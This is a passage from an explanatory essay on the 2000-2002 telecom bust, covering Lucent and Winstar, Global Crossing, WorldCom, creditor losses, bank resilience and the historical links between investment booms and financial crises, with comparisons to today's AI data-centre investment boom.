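In May 2000 a group of banks agreed to lend Winstar $1.15 billion, and Winstar used this and other money to repay the roughly $1.2 billion it owed Lucent. Lucent could have stopped lending then, but it wanted to keep the customer, so on the same day it opened a second credit line, under which Winstar could owe up to $1 billion at any one time. Lucent's security now covered mainly the equipment it financed, and the banks had taken over the claim on Winstar's other assets.

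As Lucent's own sales weakened, it pressed Winstar to buy things it did not need. On average, Winstar bought eight times as much from Lucent in the last month of a quarter as in other months. In September 2000 Winstar agreed to pay $135 million for software, of which less than $20 million worth was useful to it. The bankruptcy court found that Lucent had used Winstar "as a mere instrumentality to inflate Lucent's own revenues." Lucent replied that it had only driven a hard bargain with a willing customer, but the appeals judges rejected that defence. Lucent later admitted that it had accounted for the software deal improperly.

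The extra purchases pushed Winstar's debt to Lucent above $500 million, which allowed Lucent to formally demand that Winstar refinance the loans. Such a demand would have alerted everyone else to how weak Winstar was. Lucent waited until others had put in more money. In December 2000 a rival supplier, Siemens, lent Winstar $200 million, and Winstar paid Lucent $188.2 million of it the same day.

Lucent stopped paying Winstar for construction work in early 2001 and declared it in default on 16 April. Winstar missed $75 million of interest the next day and filed for bankruptcy on 18 April. It sued Lucent for $10 billion, claiming that Lucent's missed payments had caused its collapse. According to CNN Money's *Winstar files bankruptcy* (2001), Winstar then had total debts of $6.3 billion, including about $700 million owed to Lucent.

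Lucent's refusal to pay probably affected when Winstar went bankrupt more than whether it did. The courts found that Lucent wrongly withheld about $62 million, a small sum compared with Winstar's $6.3 billion of debt. Even at 5% interest, that debt would cost $315 million a year, while IDT (2001), the phone company that bought what was left of Winstar, put Winstar's annual revenue at about $200 million.

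IDT paid $42.5 million for nearly all of Winstar's operating assets in December 2001, less than 1% of what Winstar owed. Lucent had filed claims of nearly $1 billion, and the trustee winding up Winstar recognised about $21 million of them as secured. The trustee also demanded that Lucent return the $188.2 million Winstar had paid it. Bankruptcy law normally lets a trustee reclaim only payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, but extends this to a year if the creditor was an insider. The appeals judges agreed that Lucent had been an insider.

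Lucent announced a loss of $3.69 billion for the quarter, or $1.08 a share. Loans to Winstar and some investment losses accounted for 15 cents of that, about 14%, according to News On 6's *Lucent posts greater-than-expected second quarter loss of $3.7 billion* (2001), but the cost of shrinking the company was far larger.

Over the following months Lucent lost more from lost orders than from bad loans. CIOL reported that its sales fell 26% to $21.3 billion in the year to September 2001. They fell to $12.3 billion the year after, according to figures in CRN's *Lucent Reports Net Loss of $2.81 Billion in Fourth Quarter* (2002). A supplier that had made no loans would also have suffered most of that fall, because carriers across the industry were cutting their spending. The chain of defaults stopped at Lucent, which in September 2001 still had $2.4 billion in cash and had drawn only $1 billion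 of its $4 billion in bank credit.

### Global Crossing and the unused fibre

Global Crossing was the clearest case of overbuilding. Gary Winnick founded it in 1997, and within five years its cables linked more than 200 cities in 27 countries. Investors once valued it at more than $50 billion. Knowledge at Wharton explained that the company never made a profit because it could not find enough customers for its capacity.

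Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy on 28 January 2002. Its listed assets of $22.4 billion were more than enough to cover its debts of $12.4 billion, but company accounts usually value assets starting from what the company paid for them, while buyers care about what the assets will earn. Two Asian companies, Hutchison Whampoa and Singapore Technologies Telemedia, offered $750 million for 79% of the reorganised business, valuing it at about $950 million. The creditors refused. In August they accepted $250 million from the same buyers for a smaller majority stake, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Crossing to Be Sold at Bargain-Basement Price*. An analyst told Taipei Times (2002) that there was "still so much more supply than demand".

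Prices for rights to use other companies' fibre fell just as far. In 1998 the carrier Star Telecommunications paid about $68 million for long-term capacity on two national US networks, according to Light Reading's *IDT acquires network from the estate of Star Telecommunications*. IDT bought those rights from Star's bankrupt estate in 2002, reportedly for $600,000, less than 1% of the original price. A single bankruptcy auction may overstate the general fall, since the seller could not wait for a better offer.

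The amount of idle fibre depends on whether one counts only strands with no equipment at their ends or also the spare capacity of strands in use. That spare capacity was large, because newer equipment could multiply the amount a strand carried. A carrier that could upgrade its own strands therefore had little reason to pay much for another company's cable.

This capacity remained after the bankruptcies, and its new owners had paid very little for it. A company that buys a network for 1% of what it cost to build can make a good return at prices that would ruin a competitor still paying interest on the full cost of its own. Each cheap sale therefore made the surviving carriers' debts harder to service.

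### WorldCom

The largest failure was WorldCom, the carrier linked to the claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. Fraud played a big part. Silicon Flatirons' *Telecommunications and Bankruptcy* reports that WorldCom misstated its earnings by more than $11 billion, and argues that the fraud delayed its collapse. Rating agencies considered its bonds investment grade until May 2002. Two months later it defaulted on about $23 billion of bonds by Moody's count, or about $30 billion by Altman and Bana's.

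Altman and Bana ran WorldCom's accounts through their model for predicting bankruptcy. Even after they corrected for the fraud, the company's score did not suggest it was about to fail, though it was at junk level well before the rating agencies rated the company junk. They conclude that WorldCom went bankrupt because it lost its credibility and could no longer refinance its debts. People who had bought its bonds at 40 cents on the dollar a few months earlier now held bonds worth 12 to 14 cents.

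Fraud cannot explain the telecom bust as a whole, because defaults were already widespread before the WorldCom scandal broke. Telecom companies accounted for 55% of the junk bonds that defaulted in the United States in 2001, or about $35 billion. In 2002 they accounted for 52%, or about $50 billion, but only about $21 billion excluding WorldCom. Moody's counts defaulting companies instead of dollars, so WorldCom has no more weight in its figures than a small carrier. By that count, the US junk default rate peaked at 10.7% in January 2002, six months before WorldCom failed, and had fallen to 8.1% by December, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Despite December Recovery, Junk Defaults Set Annual Record* (2003).

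The two causes are connected. If WorldCom's accounts had been honest, lenders would probably have stopped lending sooner, when it owed less. WorldCom was also selling into the same glutted market as Global Crossing, which made it harder to report good results honestly.

### How much creditors lost

Altman and Bana's figures for US junk bonds show how fast defaults grew. The recovery column gives the average market price shortly after default, as a percentage of face value. Creditors who waited for the bankruptcy courts may have received more or less than this. The last column includes cable television and other communications companies as well as telecom carriers.

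| Year | Defaulted bonds ($ billion) | Default rate | Recovery rate | Communications companies in default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 23.5 | 4.1% | 27.9% | 11 |
| 2000 | 30.3 | 5.1% | 26.4% | 8 |
| 2001 | 63.6 | 9.8% | 25.5% | 39 |
| 2002 | 96.9 | 12.8% | 25.3% | 26 |

Defaulted telecom bonds did much worse than average, recovering about 16% in both 2001 and 2002. Judging by the 2002 figures, other companies' defaulted bonds recovered about 35% that year, not far below the long-run median of 39%. The telecom defaults of those two years cost US bondholders roughly $70 billion. In Europe's young junk bond market, companies defaulted in 2002 on €17.7 billion of the €43.7 billion outstanding at the start of the year, and telecom companies accounted for more than 90% of the defaults.

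Altman and Bana blame the low prices partly on a shortage of buyers. Only a small group of funds specialises in defaulted bonds, and in 2002 sellers offered them far more than usual. This fits Shleifer and Vishny's account of fire sales. So does the rise in the recovery rate to about 45% in 2003, when defaults fell to $38.5 billion, according to *Defaults and Returns in the High Yield Market*. Another possible explanation for the rise is that fewer of the 2003 defaults involved half-empty networks, which were worth little even to patient buyers.

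Bonds worth $158.5 billion lost their investment-grade ratings in 2002, up from $61 billion in 2001, and some of their owners had to sell. The prices of these bonds help show how much forced selling mattered. Among the downgraded bonds that defaulted in 2002, the average price at the downgrade was about 60 cents on the dollar, against 76 cents in earlier decades. After the default they were worth about 20 cents, so the forced sellers had avoided a larger loss, and the buyers did not get the bargain they should have had in a fire sale. But the average excludes downgraded bonds that did not default, and buyers of those may have had a bargain.

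Companies outside telecom also paid more to borrow. At the end of September 2002 the average credit spread on US junk bonds was 10.1 percentage points, close to a record. Even for companies rated AA, A and BBB, spreads at the end of the year were the widest Altman and Bana had ever seen. The telecom defaults were only one reason; the others included a recession and the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Yet sales of new junk bonds fell by only a quarter that year, and Altman and Bana describe the market's decline as "orderly with little panic". By the end of January 2003 the junk spread had narrowed to 7.8 points.

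## Why did the telecom losses not cause a banking crisis?

US banks survived the telecom losses because their loans to telecom companies were small relative to their capital. Shareholders and bondholders lost far more, but most of them had not borrowed to invest, so they did not have to sell. Large interest rate cuts and a strong housing market also helped the banks' other customers keep up their loan payments. Even so, British insurers had to sell shares into a falling market, and in the autumn of 2002 weaker companies could hardly sell any bonds.

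### Where the losses landed

Shareholders lost by far the most. BIS's *73rd Annual Report* estimates that the world's listed companies, in all industries, lost about $13 trillion of market value in the three years from March 2000. US bondholders lost roughly $70 billion on telecom defaults in 2001 and 2002, and the equipment makers' bad loans were smaller still.

Mutual funds, pension funds and insurers owned many of these shares and bonds. When an ordinary bond fund loses money, its savers' holdings are worth less. A pension fund that has promised fixed pensions cannot pass on its losses this way, so it asks the employer for more money. BIS found that many employers, typically large industrial companies, had to pay more into their pension funds just as their profits were falling. Standard & Poor's downgraded several US companies in October 2002 partly because of shortfalls in their pension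 funds. So a manufacturer that had never dealt with a telecom company could end up paying more to borrow, although this took years rather than days.

Insurers did worse than banks. A few small ones failed, and others cut their dividends or raised new capital. British insurers suffered most because they had traditionally owned a lot of shares, while regulation kept most US insurers from doing the same.

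The best figures for banks come from the Shared National Credit review, in which US regulators examine loans of at least $20 million shared by three or more lenders. The 2002 results are in the Federal Reserve's *Bank Regulatory Agencies Find Adversely Rated Syndicated Loans Continue to Increase* (2002). In the table, "troubled" means examiners saw well-defined weaknesses in the loan, including default in some cases, and "loss" is the worst category of troubled loan.

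| Holder of telecom and cable loans | Total commitments, 2002 ($ billion) | Troubled, 2002 ($ billion) | Of which loss ($ billion) | Troubled share, 2001 | Troubled share, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks | 45.0 | 10.8 | 1.8 | 3.3% | 24.0% |
| Foreign banks | 60.0 | 15.0 | 3.2 | 3.3% | 25.0% |
| Nonbanks | 29.4 | 10.5 | 2.6 | 10.0% | 35.8% |
| All holders | 134.4 | 36.3 | 7.6 | 3.9% | 27.0% |

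In one year the troubled share of telecom loans rose from about 4% to more than 25%. Telecom and cable accounted for three quarters of the increase in troubled loans across all industries. Nonbanks, such as funds and insurers, held 22% of telecom loans but only 10% of all syndicated loans. Their loans look especially bad partly because some of them bought distressed loans at a discount, which the review counts at face value.

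US commercial banks had $633 billion of equity capital at the end of 2002, according to Carlson and Perli's *Profits and Balance Sheet Developments at U.S. Commercial Banks in 2002*. Their $10.8 billion of troubled telecom loans was about 1.7% of that. If they had lost the full $45 billion, including undrawn credit lines, they would have lost about 7% of their capital.

An average can hide a very large exposure at one bank, but even JPMorgan Chase, a big lender to the industry, made a profit of about $1.7 billion in 2002. It had warned that September that bad commercial loans, mostly to telecom and cable companies, would cost it about $1.4 billion that quarter. Citigroup, which was larger and had a huge consumer business, earned about $15 billion that year. Investors sued both banks for helping WorldCom sell its bonds. Citigroup settled for $2.65 billion in 2004 and JPMorgan for $2 billion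 in 2005. Each settlement was larger than the $1.8 billion of telecom loans that examiners had classified as losses at all US banks combined.

US banks and savings institutions as a whole earned a record $105.4 billion in 2002, 21% more than in 2001, according to the *Quarterly Banking Profile* of the FDIC, the agency that insures US bank deposits. Eleven of the more than 9,000 institutions failed, up from four the year before. Ten of the eleven were commercial banks. The FDIC put their combined assets at only about $2.5 billion and estimated that their failures cost its insurance fund $628 million.

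Europe is harder to judge because the US review leaves out most of European banks' loans to European carriers. Bank profits fell much further there. Pre-tax profit dropped from 0.53% of assets in 2000 to 0.05% in 2002 at Germany's four biggest banks, and from 0.96% to 0.08% at the two biggest Swiss banks. The BIS attributed the German slump mainly to a weak economy and chronically thin margins, and judged that the banks still had adequate capital on the whole.

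### Did spreading the risk save the banks?

In a November 2002 speech, Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued that a telecom collapse on this scale would have caused severe distress across the financial system in earlier decades (Greenspan 2002, *International Financial Risk Management*). Banks now had more capital, he said, and better ways to pass on risk. They could share a loan among many lenders, sell it, or buy a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if the borrower defaults. He said these tools had moved losses from banks, which rely on short-term funding, to insurers and pension funds with long-term obligations or to investors with no debts.

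By a rough estimate, the US banking system would have survived even if it had kept all $36.3 billion of the troubled telecom loans, including those that foreign banks and nonbanks held. The loans equaled 5.7% of US banks' capital, and the banks would have recovered some of the money.

Sharing loans probably mattered more for individual banks. Winstar's lenders had promised it $1.15 billion. A single bank with $5 billion of capital that lent the whole amount and recovered nothing would lose 23% of its capital. If ten such banks shared the loan equally, each would lose 2.3%.

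The bond market did more to protect the banks. If the banks had also held the telecom bonds and lost the $70 billion that bondholders lost, the loss would have equalled 11% of their capital, or two thirds of a record year's profits. The banking system might still have survived, but some banks would have failed and many others would have cut their lending. BIS also lists the shift from bank loans to bonds among the reasons banks held up.

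Credit default swaps can explain little of why US banks avoided a crisis. The regulators' loan figures don't subtract hedges, so the banks' exposure was modest even without swaps. At the end of 2002, US banks had bought about $60 billion more protection than they had sold, equal to roughly 8% of their business loans. That figure covers all borrowers, not just telecom companies, and in some earlier periods the banks had sold more protection than they had bought.

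The swaps did not always move risk to someone better able to bear it. BIS cites a survey by the rating agency Fitch, which found that insurers and specialist bond guarantors were large net sellers of protection. In Europe, big banks had bought protection from smaller regional banks that wanted extra income. Greenspan acknowledged that a widespread credit downturn had yet to test the market. When the next downturn tested it, AIG, an insurer that had sold this kind of protection, needed a rescue. Naked Capitalism's *Greenspan Now Blames the Risk Models* (2008) quotes a March 2008 article in which Greenspan asked how risk management systems had gone so wrong.

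Greenspan's point about long-term funding is stronger. A bond fund or pension fund that lost money on WorldCom had no overnight loans to repay. But investors with long-term funding can still be forced to sell, as the British insurers were.

### Capital, interest rates and housing

US banks and savings institutions had equity capital of 9.2% of their assets at the end of 2002, so their leverage was about 11. They had added capital during the bust, raising the ratio from 8.35% in 1999. The extra capital made them safer, but the telecom losses were small enough that they would probably have survived with much less. Even with half as much capital, their troubled telecom loans would have equalled only 3.4% of it. More capital may also have helped by keeping depositors and other lenders calm, an effect that loss figures don't measure.

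It is also hard to separate capital from profits, because banks build capital by keeping profits. And the profits depended partly on interest rates. The Federal Reserve cut its target for overnight rates from 6.5% to 1.75% in the course of 2001, and to 1.25% in November 2002. Carlson and Perli describe several ways this helped banks:

- Savers who were nervous about shares moved money into bank deposits, on which banks now paid very little.
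- The bonds that banks already owned rose in price, and banks sold some at a profit.
- Borrowers could refinance at lower rates, so fewer of them fell behind.

An accounting change unrelated to the economy also raised banks' reported profits in 2002, because banks no longer had to deduct a regular charge for past takeovers.

Households kept borrowing and spending. Banks' home mortgage lending grew by 19.9% in 2002, while their loans to businesses shrank by 7.3%. Americans also borrowed against the rising value of their houses, which Greenspan called "critical in supporting consumer outlays". The household boom also led to losses on credit card debt. Banks wrote off $4.2 billion more of it in 2002 than in 2001, twice the increase for business loans, but credit card lenders charged enough interest to remain the most profitable group in the industry.

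In past cycles, house prices tended to start falling about two years after share prices peaked, often because central banks were raising rates to fight inflation. During the telecom bust, inflation was low, central banks cut rates, and house prices rose. The BIS credits the cuts with supporting house prices. The effects of the rate cuts and of the housing market are therefore almost impossible to separate.

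Banks in other countries faced the same telecom bust, but their housing markets differed widely. In 2002, house prices rose 23.9% in Britain and 1% in Germany. Big British banks earned a pre-tax profit of 1.11% of assets that year, compared with 0.05% for big German banks. Switzerland fits this pattern less well, because house prices rose 4.9% but banks made hardly any profit. Its two big banks also depended heavily on investment banking, where income had slumped. The comparison suggests that a healthy home market mattered more to banks than avoiding telecom companies, but the countries are too few and differ in too many other ways to prove it.

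### Did other borrowers lose credit?

Business lending fell by 7.3%, after falling 6.7% the year before, but the decline seems too narrow to be a sign of the general credit squeeze that would make the bust a systemic deleveraging. In an analysis for Carlson and Perli's article, the Federal Reserve economist Egon Zakrajsek found that all of the fall took place at the 100 largest banks, and that only their loans to larger businesses shrank. Small businesses' borrowing kept growing. In the recession of 1990–91, by contrast, lending had fallen at both large and small banks.

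Companies needed fewer loans because they were investing less and running down their stocks of goods. Many larger companies also sold bonds to lock in low long-term rates and used the money to repay their banks. Lower demand only partly explains the fall in lending. Large banks also raised the margin they charged on big loans, which suggests that they had become more cautious. But they cut rates on small loans slightly faster than their funding costs fell, which is evidence against a shortage of bank capital. Such a shortage would have hurt small firms most because they cannot sell bonds.

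The market for commercial paper, the short-term IOUs that large companies sell to investors, shrank much more. The amount US nonfinancial companies had outstanding roughly halved between the end of 2000 and the end of 2002. A company that sells commercial paper normally needs a bank to promise a loan in case investors stop buying. BIS reports that banks became less willing to make that promise as they got better at measuring its risk. But companies also wanted longer-term debt while rates were low. Companies that could replace the paper with bonds became safer, because they no longer had to find new lenders every few weeks. The others were left exposed to the bond market, which had its own crisis in the second half of 2002.

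### The bond market in the autumn of 2002

Between late June and mid-October 2002, the average credit spread on longer-term US bonds rated BBB, the lowest investment grade, widened by 1.3 percentage points to about 4. The BIS found no higher level in the previous 50 years. Companies with weaker ratings almost entirely lost access to the bond market.

Defaults and downgrades had already passed their peak and company profit margins were rising slightly, yet sound borrowers were paying more for credit than their prospects could explain. Such evidence would point to a systemic deleveraging. The carmaker Ford was among the companies hit hardest, because investors feared that it would lose its investment-grade rating.

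Rules about ratings seem to have caused much of the trouble. Institutions barred from owning junk bonds sold bonds that looked likely to be downgraded to junk. The natural buyers were junk bond investors, but some had bought WorldCom's bonds after its downgrade in May, lost heavily in June, and were now wary of the next company to be downgraded. Meanwhile, by the BIS's count, the debt that lost its investment-grade rating that year equalled as much as a quarter of all junk-rated debt outstanding at the end of the year.

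The squeeze also reached governments with no connection to telecom. Credit spreads widened for Mexico and Poland, both rated investment grade. Brazil fared much worse and needed a $30 billion agreement with the International Monetary Fund, but its problems had begun in May with worries about an election.

The market began to recover in mid-October, three weeks before the Federal Reserve cut rates again. Low prices led investors to buy the debt of companies that had assets to sell or a believable plan to restructure. Government bonds also paid so little that riskier bonds looked tempting. In November the British bank HSBC bid for Household International, a US consumer lender that was having trouble raising money, and this reassured investors about other struggling borrowers. By April 2003 the BBB spread had halved.

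The recovery began before the November rate cut, so the cut did not trigger it, although investors may have expected the cut, and earlier cuts had already made safe bonds unattractive. The recovery probably required buyers with money of their own. If the usual buyers had been reducing their own debt, as in 2008, low prices alone would not have attracted them.

### Insurers selling into a falling market

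British rules required insurers to hold assets worth at least 4% more than their liabilities, according to The Independent. A life insurer therefore could not always wait out a fall in share prices, even though most of its policyholders would not collect for years.

An insurer that owes policyholders 100 and has assets of 110, including 60 in shares, has capital of 10 and leverage of 11, about the same as a US bank's. If share prices fall by 10%, it loses 6 and is left with 104, exactly the required minimum. Another 10% fall would cost it 5.4 and leave it with less than it owes. Selling half its shares after the first fall would halve the second loss, so the insurer sells even though no creditor has asked for money. Its sales lower the price for every other insurer in the same position.

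Insurers owned more than a fifth of the British stock market, according to The Independent's *Legal & General first insurer to get solvency waiver*. In January 2003 the FTSE 100 index of large British companies fell by 9.5%. Investors did not know how much the insurers would have to sell or when, and the BIS thinks this uncertainty made prices in Europe fall further than the sales alone would have.

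The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the regulator at the time, had seen the danger earlier. It relaxed a related test twice in 2001, first when markets fell and then after the September 11 attacks, according to Cover's *FSA takes preventive measures*. In October 2002 it said that insurers could withstand further falls. Four months later its *Letter To CEOs Of Life Insurance Firms* (2003) invited them to apply for waivers from parts of the solvency rules. The FSA warned of a "downward spiral in equity market prices" and admitted that the rules could push firms to sell shares that were prudent to keep. It stressed that few firms were close to the minimum, and that a firm below it could still be able to pay its policyholders.

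The FTSE 100 rose by 4% on the next trading day. Legal & General later became the first insurer to receive a waiver. The FSA then proposed new rules that took account of insurers' ability to cut bonuses for policyholders when markets fell.

The effect of the insurers' selling is disputed. The Bank of England's *Procyclicality and structural trends in investment allocation by insurance companies* (2014) found that British insurers' shareholdings dropped sharply in the early 2000s, as the theory of forced selling predicts. But insurers did not buy shares back when the market recovered before 2007, so some of the selling was probably a permanent move into bonds. The data are also annual and measured at market prices, which makes it hard to tell sales from falls in value. One day's rise in the index is also weak evidence of how much the selling affected prices.

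However much selling there was, the FSA could relieve the pressure because it had written the rule, whereas a regulator cannot waive a private lender's margin call.

### State support for France Télécom

France Télécom owed more than twice what WorldCom defaulted on, but it did not default. France's finance minister, Francis Mer, said publicly in July 2002 that the state would act if the company got into difficulty, and the state later backed its share sale.

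It might have managed without state support, since it had millions of paying customers and investors had been eager to buy its bonds a year earlier. But a default would have hit European banks and insurers when they were weakest. Europe's experience is therefore weaker evidence than America's that private investors can absorb a telecom bust without state help.

### The cost to the rest of the economy

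The United States had a short recession, which the National Bureau of Economic Research dates from March to November 2001. Output barely fell, but employment recovered slowly. Unemployment rose from 3.9% at the end of 2000 to 6.3% in June 2003. Payrolls shrank by about 2.7 million jobs between early 2001 and August 2003, and did not return to their old level until early 2005.

Between 2000 and 2002, listed US carriers cut their capital spending by an amount equal to about 0.7% of US output. That is large for one industry, and it excludes the cuts that equipment makers like Lucent made in response. But other technology companies were also investing less, and the September 11 attacks and the accounting scandals hurt the economy too, so there is no good way to tell how many of the lost jobs were due to telecom.

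### Did the rate cuts lead to the crisis of 2008?

Some economists think that the Federal Reserve softened this recession by starting a housing boom that ended much worse. John Taylor of Stanford University made the best-known case for this view in 2007. His formula for setting interest rates gives 4% when inflation is 2% and the economy is at normal capacity. It adds one and a half points for each extra point of inflation and subtracts half a point for each percentage point by which output falls below normal. With inflation at 2% and output 2% below normal, the formula gives 3%. The Federal Reserve cut its rate to 1% in June 2003 and kept it there for a year. Taylor's simulations suggested that much of the housing boom would not have happened if the Federal Reserve had followed the formula more closely.

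The BIS saw part of the danger at the time. In its report on 2002–03, it warned that a fall in house prices could hurt banks because so many of their loans were secured on property, and noted that subprime borrowers were already under considerable stress. Greenspan had credited borrowing against houses with supporting the economy, so defenders of the rate cuts can hardly argue that the cuts had no effect on household debt.

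Greenspan replied that house prices depend on long-term mortgage rates, which global savings had pushed down and which the Federal Reserve did not control. When the Fed raised its overnight rate from 1% to 5.25% between 2004 and 2006, long-term rates hardly moved. His successor, Ben Bernanke, added in 2010 that Taylor's formula gives a rate much closer to the actual one if it uses forecast inflation instead of past inflation. He also found that differences in monetary policy explained little of the difference in house prices between countries, and he put more blame on loose mortgage lending.

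The BIS's house price figures for 2002 partly support both sides. Prices rose 18.5% in Australia and 23.9% in Britain, where central banks had kept rates at 4% or more, but only 6.9% in the United States, where rates were lower. Spain and Germany had the same central bank and the same overnight rate, but prices rose 17.4% in Spain and only 1% in Germany. So low rates cannot have been enough to cause a boom. Taylor's supporters answer that the same rate was effectively lower in Spain, where inflation was higher, so their theory would predict a boom there.

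The rate cuts probably added to the housing boom, especially in its early years, but many of the worst mortgages came in 2005 and 2006, when the Federal Reserve was raising rates. Cheap credit also cannot explain why firms with leverage of 30 or more held so much of the mortgage risk and funded it with overnight loans. If they had used long-term funding and more capital, the housing bust would still have been costly, but it might have been more like the telecom bust.

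## When have other investment booms ended in financial crises?

Most share price booms do not end in a banking crisis, and the telecom boom did not either. A crisis is much more likely when business debt is also growing quickly. Since 1950, countries with both a share price boom and fast-growing business debt have had a crisis within three years about 45% of the time, compared with 12% across all years. The United States almost certainly does not meet this test in 2026, because its business debt has not been growing faster than its economy. But many crises have occurred in countries that did not meet the test, and two railway booms in the 19th century ended in panics that did not start in the railways' own bonds.

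### Booms with and without borrowing

In *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), the economists Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor studied share and house prices in 17 rich countries since 1870. They counted a boom as a bubble if inflation-adjusted prices rose well above their trend and then fell by more than 15% within three years. The recessions that followed were deeper, and the recoveries slower, when bank lending had grown quickly before the crash. Housing bubbles with a lot of lending behind them did the most damage.

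*Bubbles, Credit, and Their Consequences*, the San Francisco Fed's summary of this work, links 41 of 65 postwar recessions to bubbles. Thirty of the 41 involved only share prices. Housing bubbles were rarer, but more than half of them ended in a financial crisis.

The definition includes only booms that ended in a crash, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely a current boom is to end in one. The contrast between housing and shares is also based on only 11 postwar recessions that involved a housing bubble.

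Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022), in *Predictable Financial Crises*, looked instead at what people could have measured at the time. Using data for 42 countries from 1950 to 2016, they calculated for each country and year how much nonfinancial business debt had grown relative to GDP, and how much inflation-adjusted share prices had risen, over the previous three years. They then counted how often a crisis began within the next three years. They defined a crisis as either a panic in which short-term lenders pulled their money out of banks, or widespread bank failures together with a fall of more than 30% in bank shares.

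The table gives the percentage of cases in which a crisis followed.

| Three-year change in real share prices | Debt ratio: lowest fifth (down more than 2.8 points) | Second fifth | Middle fifth | Fourth fifth (up 4.0 to 9.0 points) | Highest fifth (up more than 9.0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third (down more than about 8%) | 4.2 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 19.3 |
| Middle third | 3.5 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 19.4 |
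| Highest third (up more than about 30%) | 11.5 | 9.3 | 11.1 | 19.3 | 45.3 |

Greenwood and colleagues call the bottom right cell the red zone. A crisis followed 34 of its 75 country-years. In the rest of the bottom row, which matters just as much for AI, share prices soared but debt grew slowly or shrank relative to GDP. A crisis followed 9% to 12% of the time in those cells, no more than the average for all years.

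The 45% figure is less solid than it looks because red-zone years come in runs. Denmark was in the zone in 2005, 2006 and 2007, and all three years count as correct warnings of its 2008 crisis. In total, the 34 correct warnings relate to only 20 crises. The economists also set the cutoffs using data from the whole period, including years after a given boom, but this made little difference. When they used only earlier data, the estimated rise in crisis risk fell from 38 percentage points to 34.

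Missed crises are a bigger problem, since 30 of the 50 crises had no business red zone in the preceding three years. A looser yellow zone, in which debt has risen by more than 4.0 points and share prices are outside the lowest third, came before 33 of the 50, but only 23% of yellow-zone years led to a crisis.

The red zone also produces false alarms. Many countries entered it between 1997 and 1999, during the telecom boom, and Greenwood and colleagues note that the warnings from the late 1990s were all false alarms. Sweden was in the zone from 1987 to 1989 and had a banking crisis in 1991. It was there again in 1998 but had no crisis until 2008. The first Swedish boom was largely in property, financed by loans from banks and finance companies, while the second was largely in technology shares.

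### What companies borrowed for

Müller and Verner (2023), in *Credit Allocation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, tested whether it matters which industries borrow. They assembled data on lending by sector for 117 countries since 1940 and divided borrowers into those whose products can be traded across borders, such as manufacturers, and those that mostly serve local customers, such as builders and shops. Fast growth in lending to the second group, the non-tradable sector, tended to come before financial crises and slower economic growth. They found no higher risk of a crisis after fast growth in lending to the tradable sector, and such lending growth was associated with lasting gains in output and productivity.

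Their explanation is that companies in the non-tradable sector tend to be smaller, borrow more against real estate, and default more often in a crisis. Rising property prices let these companies borrow more, their spending pushes prices up further, and the process reverses when prices fall.

Telecom companies and data centres are both mixed cases. Telecom is a non-tradable business because a phone network mostly serves the place where it stands, but the big borrowers were large companies, and lenders relied on their share prices more than on land. Data centre owners can sell computing power to customers abroad, and the largest are among the most profitable companies in the world. But a project vehicle that borrows against a single building and its lease is a lot like a property company. Broad sector categories are not enough to determine which resemblance matters more.

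Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s and Australia's mining boom in the 2000s were two of the largest investment booms of recent decades, but only Japan's ended in a banking crisis. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, estimate that both were more than five times as large, relative to GDP, as the AI boom was by mid-2025. Japanese companies had borrowed heavily from banks against land, and the crisis lasted for much of the 1990s. In 1988 Japan was in the red zone for business debt and in the equivalent zone for household debt and house prices, a combination that led to a crisis in 15 of 19 cases. Australian mining companies paid for much of their expansion out of profits and sold their ore abroad.

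A boom's size is also a poor guide to the economic slowdown that follows. By mid-2025, AI investment had risen by about 1% of US GDP, half as much as information technology investment rose in the 1990s. But the 1990s technology boom was itself among the smaller booms that Aldasoro and colleagues compared, and it was followed by the sharpest slowdown.

### Do share booms make banks more fragile?

*Asset Price Bubbles and Systemic Risk* (2019) suggests that share booms are more dangerous than these crisis counts imply. Brunnermeier, Rother and Schnabel followed 1,264 financial institutions in 17 countries from 1987 to 2015. They identified bubbles with a statistical test for explosive price growth, to avoid picking only the famous ones. They then estimated how much larger the financial system's losses would be in a bad period if a particular bank got into trouble.

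For a typical bank, this measure was about 22% higher during a share boom or bust than in normal times. It was 6% higher during housing booms and 15% higher during housing busts. Bank size made the biggest difference. For banks larger than 95% of the others, the measure rose by almost 60% in a share bust and about 70% in a housing bust.

These results do not contradict Greenwood and colleagues, because a fragile banking system can avoid a crisis if nothing hits it hard enough. The results may also overstate the danger from share bubbles, because they measure bank risk using banks' own share prices, which tend to move with the rest of the market during turmoil. When Brunnermeier and colleagues allowed for this overlap, the increase in risk during share bubbles was smaller in some versions of the test. They also do not claim that bubbles cause the increase. Still, the importance of bank size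 is a reason to look at a few large lenders individually, since national totals can hide them.

### British railways and the panic of 1847

The BIS has compared data centres to railways, as Crosman (2026) reported in *AI boom could cause the next economic crash, BIS warns*. Parliament approved thousands of miles of new British line in 1845 and 1846. Investors in railway shares put down a deposit, often a tenth of the price, and promised to pay the rest when the company called for it.

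Share prices peaked in 1845, but most of the construction came later, so the companies kept calling on shareholders for money as share prices fell. The companies spent around £40 million in 1847, roughly 7% of national income. They also borrowed from the public, although the law generally limited their loans to a third of their share capital. The larger obligation was what shareholders owed the companies, and to pay it, shareholders had to withdraw savings, sell other investments or borrow.

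Money was already scarce because, after the bad harvest of 1846, Britain had to import grain and pay for some of it in gold. An 1844 law required the Bank of England to back extra banknotes with gold, so the Bank could lend less as gold left the country. Then grain prices collapsed in the summer of 1847 and ruined merchants who had bought at high prices. These merchants had paid for their cargoes with bills, IOUs due within a few months, which were held by banks and bill brokers. In October, after the Bank of England restricted its lending, several banks closed, including the Royal Bank of Liverpool. The panic eased on 25 October, when the government allowed the Bank to exceed its limit on notes, although the Bank never needed to do so.

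The railways' share of the blame is disputed. The first firms to fail dealt in grain, and a bad harvest and a rigid limit on banknotes might together have caused a panic anyway. But the railway companies were drawing cash from the market where merchants needed to renew their bills, and the companies could not easily stop because a half-built line earned nothing.

### American railroads and the panic of 1873

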